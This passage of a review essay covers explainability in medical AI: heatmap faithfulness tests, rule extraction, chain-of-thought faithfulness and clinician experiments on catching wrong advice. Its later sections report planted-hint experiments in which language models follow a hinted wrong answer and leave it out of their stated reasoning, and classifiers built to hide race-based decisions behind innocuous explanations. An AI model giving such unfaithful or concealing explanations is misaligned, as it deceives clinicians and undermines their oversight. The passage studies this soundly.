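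**Abstention** means that the system gives no answer when it is too uncertain. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) recommend it as a safeguard in *Second opinion needed*. (Beam also co-wrote the "false hope" argument.) Kelly's example is PrISM, a prototype that screens patients for treatment at a Danish online mental health service. It could abstain and pass a case to a clinician whenever it was more uncertain than it had been for 95% of the validation cases.

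Abstention protects the physician from automation bias in those cases because she has no advice to defer to. But it also leaves her without help, probably with the hardest patients. *Psychosis Prognosis Predictor* measured this trade-off in a model that predicts recovery from a first episode of psychosis. As the researchers discarded more of the uncertain predictions, the rest became more accurate, but fewer patients received a prediction.

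Clinicians appear to want estimates of uncertainty at least as much as explanations. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, 22 of 23 health professionals wanted to know how uncertain a recommendation was, and 20 wanted to know which features contributed to it.

### A scan from a new machine

In a hypothetical example, a hospital tests its pneumonia system on 1,000 patients and finds it 95% accurate. A tenth of the X-rays come from a new machine.

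| | Patients | Right diagnoses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old machine | 900 | 882 | 98% |
| New machine | 100 | 68 | 68% |
| All patients | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

If the physician knows nothing about her patient's scan, 95% is a sensible estimate of the chance that the system is right. Once she learns that the scan came from the new machine, the better estimate is 68%. The overall figure is still correct, but it would make her far too confident about this patient. She can avoid this only if the hospital publishes results for each machine and the screen shows her which machine took the image.

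Such differences do occur. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) tested one system on images from three devices. Giving each device its own threshold cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third and improved screening performance, although the system alone still did worse than the existing double reading by radiologists. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers imaged the same 100 slides of thyroid cells with a scanner and a smartphone. The model ranked a malignant slide above a benign one 97.8% of the time with scanner images and 89.5% with smartphone images, a difference that must come from the images because the slides were the same.

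Some systems are less affected by a change of scanner. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* found that another mammography system detected between 76.9% and 79.9% of cancers on three makes of scanner in Britain. A hospital therefore can't assume that a new scanner will or won't cause problems. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) found that settings and software versions varied widely across 498 British machines, but it did not measure their effect on AI.

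The case is harder if the new machine arrived after the tests, because the hospital then has no accuracy figure for it. Staff would notice the problem fairly soon if they recorded which machine was used and confirmed each diagnosis. They would expect about six errors among the first 20 patients, compared with one at 95% accuracy. But the misdiagnosed patients would already have received wrong advice.

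Uncertainty estimates could protect them, but only if the estimates rise when the images are unfamiliar. One common measure, entropy, is high when a model spreads probability over several diagnoses. With two possible diagnoses, a 50–50 split gives an entropy of 1 bit and a 95–5 split gives about 0.29. A model that wrongly assigns pneumonia a 95% probability on the new images will therefore have low entropy and won't abstain. Kelly's demonstration with PrISM used negative log-likelihood, which rose as the researchers added errors to the data, but calculating it requires the correct answer, which nobody has while the patient is waiting. A simpler safeguard would be to withhold advice on images from any machine the hospital has not yet tested.

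Whether an explanation would help depends on how the system fails. If it treats a mark printed by the new machine as a sign of pneumonia, a faithful heatmap would highlight the mark. If the machine's higher contrast causes the system to classify healthy lung as hazy, the heatmap would highlight the lung and look sensible. An explanation that named the finding, such as "haze in the right lower lung", would let the physician check the image for haze. She might see that there is none, unless the higher contrast misled her too.

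### Grounds for disagreement and reasons for patients

Defenders of explanation argue that testing gives a physician no way to resolve a disagreement with the system. If she thinks the man has heart failure and an opaque system reports pneumonia, she knows one of them is wrong but not where their reasoning differs. Kempt and Nagel, whom Freyer and colleagues cite, suggest asking another physician. This is good advice when a colleague is available, but it adds to the workload that hospitals often buy such systems to reduce. She can also weigh the system's probability against her own confidence, but it gives her no reason to change her mind about a particular finding.

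Local knowledge can matter too. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that correctly treats living near a toxic factory as evidence of severe cancer. Five years later the factory closes, and the algorithm starts to overestimate severity in patients from that area, some of whom have unnecessary surgery. They think only randomized trials would reveal the overtreatment, so they also want more testing. But a list of attributions that included the patient's postcode could have alerted a local doctor who knew the factory had closed.

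Patients may also want reasons. One defender of explainability quoted by Blackman and Veerapen argues that a doctor who can explain how she reached an upsetting diagnosis treats the patient with more dignity and may make denial less likely. Blackman and Veerapen reply that doctors already diagnose idiopathic diseases, which have no known cause, and that patients can still consent to treatment if they understand its risks and benefits. This reply addresses consent better than dignity. A patient who asks "why do you think I have this?" usually wants to hear about the symptoms and test results, not the cause of the disease. A physician can answer from her own reasoning if she has examined him, but not if she has simply accepted the system's diagnosis.

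An opaque system can also hide value judgements. Véliz and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that recommends chemotherapy without revealing how it weighs a longer life against pain. Durán and Jongsma reply that the problem is a lack of choice, and that the system should list several treatments with their risks. In diagnosis, the main value judgement is often where to set the threshold, because a lower one finds more disease but causes more false alarms. A hospital can publish and debate its threshold without explaining any individual prediction.

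### Where the two sides agree

Both sides accept that explanations help developers. Freyer and colleagues found that some opponents of a general explanation requirement value explanation methods for finding biases during development but want regular audits once a system is in use. Defenders of the requirement rarely argue that an explained system needs no testing.

Some recent work combines explanation with testing. Kelly thinks explanations encourage clinicians to try a system, but hospitals should use test results to decide whether to adopt it. PrISM, Kelly's example of building trust through testing, is an interpretable model.

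The remaining disagreement is partly about evidence. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) reports that prospective studies of whether explanations reduce errors are still scarce. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, an editorial from September 2026, recommends showing clinicians the same AI predictions with and without explanations and comparing how often they detect errors. This would hold explanations to the same standard that advocates of testing apply to AI systems.

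## Whether an explanation reports what the system did

A physician can check a system's reasoning only if the explanation is faithful to what the system did. Researchers have developed tests for faithfulness, and the results depend a good deal on the kind of explanation. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites the computer scientists Jacovi and Goldberg, who argue that a strict pass-or-fail standard is unrealistic.

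An unfaithful explanation is most dangerous when it is also plausible. If the pneumonia system relies on the label in the corner of the X-ray but the heatmap highlights a random patch of shoulder, the physician will probably find this odd and examine the image again. If the heatmap highlights the lower lung instead, she may be more confident in the diagnosis than if she had seen only the word "pneumonia".

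### Rules the system ran and rules fitted afterwards

A rule trace is faithful by design because it shows the rules the system ran. Those rules can still be unsafe to follow, as the asthma rule was.

Rules fitted afterwards to imitate an opaque model agree with it only to some measured degree. Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval*, describe a model that predicts arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer. An algorithm extracted its 301 rules from a group of neural networks, choosing each condition by a measure called fidelity:

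fidelity = covered patients on whom the rule and the networks agree / all patients the rule covers.

High agreement can be misleading. In an invented example, a network diagnoses pneumonia in every patient whose X-ray was taken on the portable machine. For patients X-rayed on the fixed machine, it diagnoses pneumonia only when the X-ray shows haze and the patient has a fever. Engineers imitate the network with one rule, "if haze and fever, then pneumonia; otherwise not".

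| | Patients | Network diagnoses pneumonia | Rule diagnoses pneumonia | Rule and network agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed machine | 900 | 200 | 200 | 900 |
| Portable machine, haze and fever | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Portable machine, other patients | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| All patients | 1,000 | 300 | 250 | 950 |

The rule agrees with the network on 95% of patients. In all 50 disagreements, the network diagnosed pneumonia because of the portable machine, and few of those patients are likely to have the disease. The problem is less obvious for the 50 portable-machine patients who have haze and fever. The rule gives the right output for them, and the physician can confirm both findings, but the network would have diagnosed pneumonia without either. By Umbrico and colleagues' definition, the fidelity of "if haze and fever, then pneumonia" is 100%, because the network diagnoses pneumonia in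 all 250 patients the rule covers.

Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, show how much accuracy rules can lose when they are translated into clinical terms. They trained a network to summarize each patient as a short list of numbers, found rules in those numbers, and translated the rules into ordinary measurements. On a heart disease dataset, the original rules had a balanced accuracy of 98%, and the translated ones 72%. On most of the other datasets, the translated rules were more accurate than the originals. This helps a hospital that wants to use the translated rules directly, but it also means they aren't exact reports of the original rules, since an exact translation would be equally accurate.

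One of the translated rules predicts heart disease if the patient's maximum heart rate is above 149 and ST depression (a change in the heart tracing that can indicate poor blood supply) is 1.4 or less. A cardiologist would probably think this was backwards, since a high maximum heart rate and little ST depression are normally reassuring on an exercise test. A clinician can't tell from the rule whether the network learned the relationship the wrong way round, someone reversed the outcome labels, or the translation introduced the mistake.

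### Randomizing the network

The way a neural network's heatmap is made doesn't guarantee that it is faithful, so researchers have to test it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They made a heatmap for a trained network, replaced the weights in its top layer with random numbers, and made the heatmap again. They repeated this down through the layers until nothing the network had learned was left. If a heatmap still looks the same after this, it can't be showing what the network learned.

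Grad-CAM passed because its heatmaps changed when the network was randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, the sharper version that Selvaraju and colleagues had used to bring out the tiger cat's stripes, failed because its images hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and has not been trained to diagnose anything. Its output looked strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps. People find such images convincing partly because the images trace an object the viewer can already see.

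A second test used a network trained on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorize. If a method produces much the same heatmap for this network as for a properly trained one, the heatmap reveals nothing about how images relate to diagnoses. Grad-CAM's heatmaps changed in this test too.

Passing the weight test is only a minimum requirement, and the result depends partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on specially designed tasks, and guided backpropagation passed, although it was the component that had made Guided Grad-CAM fail.

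### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared heatmaps with radiologists' markings. All seven heatmap methods were consistently worse than radiologists at locating ten common findings, according to Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'*. Grad-CAM was furthest behind on findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

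This comparison measures plausibility more directly than faithfulness. If a network relied on the label in the corner, a faithful heatmap would highlight the label and score badly. A low score can mean that the heatmap is misleading or that the network relied on the wrong part of the image. A physician would want to know about either problem, but the comparison can't distinguish them.

The gap remains in recent tests. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on images from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomization test on both networks. On the Stanford images, its brightest point with the better network fell inside the radiologists' outline for 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for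 points marked by radiologists. Larger networks may not solve this, since *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found no consistent improvement with size.

Chapagai and colleagues then tested whether a heatmap could reveal that a particular diagnosis was wrong. They measured how concentrated each heatmap was on the chest. For example, if 90% of the highlighting falls in a chest region that covers 60% of the image, the concentration is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. If this measure exposed errors, heatmaps for correct findings would usually have higher concentrations than those for incorrect ones.

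How concentrated a heatmap was mostly did not help distinguish correct findings from wrong ones. With the better network, a randomly chosen correct finding had a more concentrated heatmap than a randomly chosen wrong one 48% of the time at the training hospital, 49% at Stanford and 62% in Hanoi, where chance would give 50% at each site. The network's confidence was a better guide, at 61% to 69%. In Hanoi, 57% of the network's reported findings were false. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps reduced it to 50%. At the training hospital, selecting by heatmap was slightly worse than keeping every finding.

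The formula behind these heatmaps helps to explain the result. For this kind of network, before Grad-CAM sets the negative cells to zero,

score = constant + average of all the cells in the map.

The heatmap shows the network's score divided among the cells of a grid. It is faithful in that sense, but it provides no independent check on whether the score is right. A confident wrong diagnosis comes from strong evidence in the network's last layer, and that evidence is usually located in the chest area of the image, as it is for a correct diagnosis.

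Chapagai and colleagues used only one measure, and no radiologist looked at the heatmaps. A heatmap that highlights the wrong part of the chest could score well on that measure and still make a radiologist suspicious. Their results are stronger evidence against using heatmaps as an automatic alarm than against showing them to an expert.

### Hiding parts of the image

A more direct test of faithfulness is to hide part of the image and see whether the prediction changes. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, defines a faithful heatmap as one that highlights every region that substantially influences the output, and no others.

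Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, applied this test to vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. They divided each chest X-ray into a grid of up to 256 patches, greyed out one patch at a time, and recorded how much the answer shifted. They compared these shifts with heatmaps of the model's "attention", the weights it gives to different parts of the image while producing its answer.

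For MedGemma, a medical model from Google, the image patches with more attention tended to matter slightly *less* to the answer (a correlation of −0.10, where +1 would be perfect agreement). Five other ways of making the heatmap produced a very weak match at best. LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, had a weak positive correlation, but a physician studying its heatmap would be looking at an image that barely affected the answer. The model gave the same answer 99.1% of the time when it received only the text.

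Two ordinary X-ray classifiers passed the tests of whether their heatmaps matched radiologists' outlines, so the tests can detect a heatmap that points to the right place. But passing only required doing better than chance. One of the classifiers put just 21% of its highlighting inside the outlines, about the same as the best of the vision-language models.

Hiding a patch of an X-ray behind a grey square produces an image unlike any the model learned from, so the answer may change because of the square rather than what it covers. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* warns that filling patches with a fixed value can distort results this way and notes that better methods are still uncommon in medical imaging. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried other fills and found no positive correlation with any of them.

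### When SHAP and LIME mislead or disagree

SHAP and LIME also work by altering inputs, which leaves them open to deception. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that decided purely on race or sex, yet both methods gave innocuous reasons for the classifiers' decisions. Researchers have since proposed defences, including *SHLIME* (2025). Few physicians need to worry that a manufacturer has done this on purpose, but a regulator or hospital that relies on such explanations to show that a system is unbiased has more reason to worry.

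Methods used honestly can also disagree about the same prediction. SHAP and LIME, for example, gave one patient's fever 20 and 30 points. Chapagai and colleagues found that such disagreement is common with X-rays. For their better network, Grad-CAM and SHAP largely agreed on which heatmaps were concentrated on the chest (correlations of 0.66 to 0.79), but LIME agreed with them much less (0.06 to 0.45). For the other network, LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well, and Grad-CAM differed from both. The methods measure slightly different things, so disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong. But a physician normally sees the output of only one, with no warning on the screen that another would have highlighted something else.

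### Planting a hint in a medical question

Language models can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It reads like a colleague's account of a case, and many developers treat it as an explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 35 medical AI papers that used chain of thought and found that 14 relied on it as a true account of how the model reached its answer.

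To test such reasoning, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a wrong answer. If the answer changes and the hint doesn't appear in the reasoning, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer.

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) ran the largest medical test, reported in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*. They used 8,627 questions and two kinds of hint: an invented clinical finding and a bare assertion that a particular option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the invented finding and 49% after the bare assertion. The two open models they tested were misled more often.

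In a subset of 1,153 questions, the open models' full reasoning mentioned the hint 81% to 98% of the time, while the final responses, which are what most users read, mentioned it 7% to 90% of the time. GPT-5.4's responses left out the bare assertion in 87% of cases, and in 61% of those the model had chosen the planted answer. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5.4's full reasoning, so outsiders can't check whether the hint appears there.

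Real patient records contain similar hints. If a referral letter for the man with the cough includes a diagnosis of pneumonia, a model may repeat it and cite his temperature and X-ray as the reasons. The physician might mistake this for independent confirmation of the letter. A hint's influence also depends on its stated source. When Linzmayer and Elhadad attributed the bare assertion to an authority, GPT-5.4 became 71 percentage points more likely to choose the planted answer, compared with 4 points when they attributed it to the patient.

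They also had a second AI try to spot misled answers, with false alarms limited to 5%. It caught 78% when it read the larger open model's full reasoning and at most 32% when it read any model's final response. The 78% is probably an overestimate, because the researchers wrote the second AI's instructions after studying the same data. Without those instructions, it caught 46%.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 medical exam questions, using the blunter hint "the correct answer is option B". The models chose the hinted wrong answer 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude 4.1 Opus mentioned it in 51% of cases but followed it about as often as the others. Earlier models had been swayed when the correct answer in the example questions was always option B, but these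 three were not.

Outside medicine, Barez and colleagues cite a test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Those models are now old. Linzmayer and Elhadad report higher figures for full reasoning, but their figures include cases in which the model resisted the hint, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't show how much newer models have improved.

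### Removing the stated reasons

Researchers can also delete a finding that the model cited and check whether the answer changes. In Afolabi and colleagues' experiment, removing the text that matched a stated step changed the answer for only about 10% of steps. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six other models on 150 questions and found that removing a cited concept changed the answer for 23.3% of concepts. The figure was 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for wrong ones.

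Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. A simpler explanation for at least some of this is that several findings often support a correct answer, so deleting one should change the answer less often. If a patient has fever, a cough and a hazy lung, a good physician would still suspect pneumonia if any one of these facts were missing, even though all three contributed to her diagnosis.

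One of their examples also shows how hard it is to delete a reason cleanly. GPT-4o-mini cited five concepts in the case of a newborn with a heart defect and a cleft palate. Removing the heart defect changed the answer, but removing the facial abnormalities did not. Two of the other concepts, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are conclusions about the baby that do not appear in the published summary of the case, so it is unclear what the researchers removed for those two.

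*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the hint test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Linzmayer and Elhadad found some support for this in 40 cases where a small open model had followed a hint without mentioning it. They copied the beginning of its reasoning onto the same question without the hint and let the model finish. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more likely the model was to choose the hinted answer. The written steps therefore helped produce the answer, but a reader could not have learned from them why the reasoning favored that answer.

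### Whether an unfaithful explanation can still help

Some explanations may be useful even if they are unfaithful. If a language model writes that the man's white cell count is 15 and his ankles are not swollen, the physician can check the laboratory report and his ankles. What she finds helps her judge whether he has pneumonia, however the model reached its answer. In the Everett trial, the physician who noticed that the AI had wrongly reported a fever needed only the patient's recorded temperature. Human colleagues also give reasons they thought of after deciding, and those reasons can still be good.

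Some developers now train models to cite evidence that supports their claims. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a system that searches for medical evidence and cites it. When the researchers rewarded the system for correctness alone, the share of claims with missing or unsupportive citations rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. When they gave no credit for correct answers with poor support, the share fell to 4.7% without a loss of accuracy. *FaithMed* (2026) takes a similar approach. In both papers, "faithful" means faithful to the evidence, so a model could meet that standard by citing an excellent trial that had no influence on its answer.

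Barez and colleagues think some unfaithful reasoning can still help a reader who verifies it, such as written steps that contain a mistake even though the model reaches the right answer, or that leave out a shortcut the model used. They consider reasoning actively misleading when it justifies an answer the model took from a hint.

The counter-argument is strongest for written reasons and rules, because they contain claims that a physician can check. A heatmap contains no such claims, so an unfaithful one with a red patch over the lung only directs her to look at the lung, which she would have done anyway.

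Checking the stated evidence also can't reveal what the explanation left out. A model that diagnosed pneumonia because of the referral letter could correctly list the fever, the white cell count and the haze, but omit the swollen ankles. The physician would confirm every item and still miss the best clue to heart failure. She might also count the same evidence twice, once from her own check and once because the system seems to have independently reached pneumonia from it. If the diagnosis came from the letter or the label in the corner of the X-ray, the system's agreement should add nothing to her confidence.

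## Whether clinicians catch more wrong advice when the AI explains itself

Finding out whether explanations help clinicians catch an AI's errors requires experiments with clinicians. Tests of faithfulness aren't enough, because a physician can benefit from an unfaithful explanation or ignore a faithful one. Researchers have run many such experiments, but few recorded what clinicians did when the AI was wrong.

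### What researchers usually measure

Ud Din and colleagues found that 33 of the 51 imaging studies they reviewed included ten or fewer clinicians. Explanations improved understanding in 25 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and improved trust in 24 of 33. Clinicians rated the explanations useful in 20 of 22 studies.

These ratings don't show that a clinician will reject wrong advice, and people can misjudge their own understanding. In one of the studies, 27 ophthalmologists looked at six kinds of explanation and often understood them less well than they thought.

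Diagnostic accuracy is a better measure, and 23 of 34 studies reported that it improved. But in some of them, the gain attributed to the explanation came from the AI's prediction. One of the review's examples of success is a study in which neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% when they used an AI's prediction with a heatmap. Their accuracy was 87.7% with the prediction alone, and the 0.8-point difference was not statistically significant.

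Some experiments can't measure whether clinicians catch errors, because the AI in them never made a mistake. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the advice was correct, so an explanation that led clinicians to accept all advice would have done very well.

Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested safety, which in the review means whether explanations stop clinicians from uncritically accepting wrong predictions. Two had positive results, two negative, one mixed and one null. The positive results came from the experiments with similar cases and paired heatmaps, both of which researchers had designed to counter automation bias. The null result came from Natali and colleagues, who added coloured heatmaps to an AI's predictions and found that 16 orthopaedists became no more accurate.

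The two negative results are weaker than they first appear. In one, by Bergomi and colleagues, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time. Ud Din and colleagues describe this in one place as the rate for deliberately wrong predictions and in another as the rate for predictions in general. A rate of 86% would be alarming for deliberately wrong predictions, but it could be quite sensible for predictions in general if the system was usually right.

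*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) reports the other negative result. Twenty-eight clinicians classified breast images as healthy, benign or malignant, in sets of ten. They read the first set unaided and saw the AI's diagnosis with the second. The next three sets added, in turn, a probability for each diagnosis, the tumour's location, and the location at low and high confidence. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the clinicians were less accurate with the detailed displays than with the diagnosis alone. But everyone saw the displays in the same order, with the most detailed one after 40 images, so tiredness could explain some of the decline. The fall in accuracy also doesn't show whether the clinicians accepted more wrong advice or rejected more right advice. Rezaeian and her co-authors conclude only that more explanation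 does not always improve trust or performance.

### Heatmaps that showed the bias

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran a much larger and more direct test, published in *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways). They assessed two cases without AI, with a baseline accuracy of 73%, and then six with AI predictions, according to *The Hospitalist*. The researchers randomly chose 226 of the clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions.

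Some predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, including one that gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows a heatmap from a biased model for a patient who did not have pneumonia. It highlights the bones, because low bone density is a sign of age. This example closely resembles the portable-machine label in the X-ray of the man with the cough. The heatmap showed that the model had relied on something irrelevant, which the physician only had to notice.

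The table gives the change in accuracy from the 73% baseline, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did about two points better than those who didn't, a difference that Healthcare Dive reports was not statistically significant. The heatmaps did no detectable harm and may have helped a little, but clinicians who saw them still lost most of the accuracy that the others lost because of the biased advice.

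These figures don't exactly measure how often clinicians caught errors, because a model that diagnoses pneumonia by age will sometimes be right about an 85-year-old. Most of the loss without heatmaps came from clinicians more often diagnosing diseases that patients did not have (lower specificity), and heatmaps did little to restore specificity.

Jabbour had expected the clinicians to notice such obviously wrong heatmaps and stop relying on the predictions. One possible reason they didn't is that heatmaps take some interpreting. The physician has to see that the highlighting misses the lungs, conclude that the model has no good grounds for its diagnosis, and then work from the rest of the case instead. Someone who doesn't know what a heatmap should look like might take highlighted bone for a harmless quirk of the software. The participants were also answering an online survey, and some may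 have barely looked at the heatmaps.

### Other tests of heatmaps

In *Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation* (2024), 35 neurosurgeons each graded 25 brain scans showing gliomas, a type of brain tumour. They answered alone, then with the prediction of an AI that was 88% accurate, and then with a heatmap as well. Jin and Fatehi, who led the study, chose a heatmap method called SmoothGrad after comparing how truthfully 16 methods explained the model, so poor results with the heatmaps would be harder to blame on the choice of method.

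The heatmap seems to have changed few of the neurosurgeons' answers. The 0.8-point gain is a net improvement of about 7 of the 875 decisions. Ud Din and colleagues report that 31% of the changes prompted by the explanation were incorrect. If the other 69% corrected a mistake, the neurosurgeons changed only about 18 answers in total.

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues specifically studied wrong advice, using 2,760 mammogram decisions by 92 radiologists. According to Ud Din and colleagues, heatmaps did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect suggestions, with or without numerical scores. The study used hand-designed explanations, so defects in Grad-CAM or any other method can't account for the result. But such explanations also can't show why a real model went wrong.

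An eye-tracking experiment by Nagendran and colleagues may help explain such results. Physicians looked at the explanations no more when the AI's recommendation was unsafe than when it was safe. They may not have noticed that anything was wrong, or they may have recognized unsafe advice from the patient's condition and seen no need to study the AI's reasons.

Evidence from real patients is scarce. Carlile and colleagues gave 45 physicians in an emergency department an AI with Grad-CAM heatmaps to help them read chest X-rays for COVID-19, and Ud Din and colleagues report that the physicians did not change their diagnoses. In another study, an AI that graded narrowing of the neck arteries on ultrasound improved diagnosis at three centres. Physicians in both studies received a prediction and an explanation together, so the effect of the explanation can't be separated from that of the prediction.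 The review found no randomized trial of explanations in clinical care.

In the Milan mammography study, by contrast, radiologists followed wrong recommendations about half as often when they saw a heatmap. That would be a large benefit, but the study had only six readers at one hospital. The experiment with 69 physicians that compared heatmaps with confirmed examples did not find this benefit, and neither did the much larger mammography experiment. Heatmaps probably make little difference to error-catching in most settings, though they may help some specialists with some images.

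### Written explanations of chest X-rays

With a written explanation, the physician doesn't have to interpret the coloured patches of a heatmap. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested whether that makes it more useful. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant read 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays: the AI's finding alone, with a Grad-CAM heatmap, with a sentence or two of explanation, or with both. The AI was wrong 30% of the time, which gave about 510 decisions on wrong advice for each display, far more than most such experiments have.

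Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays. But when the AI was wrong, participants who read only the text were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only the heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both.

Kayser and colleagues also asked three radiologists to rate the clinical accuracy of each explanation, regardless of whether the AI's finding was right. An explanation can describe an X-ray correctly and still support the wrong conclusion. In one example, the AI wrongly reported bleeding into the air sacs of the lung, but the radiologists rated its explanations highly, and participants who saw an explanation were more likely to agree with the AI. When the AI's finding was wrong but its explanation was among the more accurate ones, participants who read the text explanation were about 10 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI than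 those who saw no explanation.

Making explanations more accurate doesn't necessarily make them safer. If a model describes the haze in the man's lung perfectly and then calls it pneumonia, the accurate description lends support to the wrong diagnosis. Explanations helped participants when they were good for right findings and poor for wrong ones. When the AI wrongly reported a partly collapsed lung and gave poor reasons, participants caught the error more often than those who saw no reasons.

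This effect was stronger for heatmaps, alone or with text, than for text alone. Participants tended to go along with text explanations even when they were poor. This helped when the AI's finding was correct but badly explained, because participants were less likely to reject it.

Participants nevertheless ranked the text first of the four displays, on average, and heatmaps last. They also judged the AI with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the same classifier had produced the findings for both. Choosing an explanation by clinicians' preferences alone would therefore have meant choosing the one that did most to make them accept errors.

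### Four displays in dermatology

Xu, Hu and colleagues are more optimistic about physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (preprint December 2025; published in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026). They showed each of 153 primary care physicians 12 photographs of skin conditions and asked them to type in up to three possible diagnoses for each one. On average, the AI was wrong about two or three of the 12. They randomly assigned each physician to one of four displays: the AI's diagnosis with its confidence, a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a version of GPT-4 that can analyze images.

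When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by no more than about two points, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted the AI's errors.

But these physicians' accuracy could not have fallen far, because they were right only 11.5% of the time before they saw any advice. If they did about as well on the photographs that the AI got wrong, accepting every wrong diagnosis would have lowered their accuracy on those photographs by only about 11.5 points. Accuracy also stays the same when a physician swaps one wrong diagnosis for another. Someone who first mistook a Lyme disease rash for ringworm and then accepted the AI's diagnosis of eczema would be wrong both times, so the AI would appear to have had no effect.

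The study's other measure of over-reliance has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong. A physician who ignored the AI completely and had an 11.5% chance of getting each photograph right would still usually count as deferential. If the AI was wrong about two photographs, she would get both wrong 78% of the time (0.885²), and if it was wrong about three, she would get all three wrong 69% of the time (0.885³). This may also partly explain why deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the AI's advice.

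Physicians' accuracy rose most, by 25.8 points, with the simplest display, which showed only the AI's diagnosis and confidence. It rose by 17.7 points with the written explanation. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), and the data are compatible with written explanations being anywhere from 21 points worse to 4 points better. Written explanations did help physicians recognize when they might be wrong, which matters for oversight because they can then ask a colleague. The correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.08 without AI to a moderate 0.49 with written explanations.

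The same paper's experiment with 623 lay people is more informative about catching errors, because their accuracy had more room to drop. They judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole, and were right 69.7% of the time without help. The AI was right about 10 of the 12 photographs each person saw. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| | Diagnosis and confidence only | Written explanation |
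|---|---|---|
| AI right (10 photographs) | +8.6 | +13.4 |
| AI wrong (2 photographs) | −14.6 | −21.1 |
| All 12 photographs | +4.8 | +7.7 |

Written explanations raised people's overall accuracy the most but also made them the most vulnerable to the AI's errors. The invented example of 100 patients had the same pattern. The written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong, so it would raise average accuracy with any AI that is right more than about 58% of the time.

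### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

The best results for written explanations come from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). In the study, 101 American radiologists each typed in diagnoses for 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. Some radiologists worked without AI. The others received one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a standard answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

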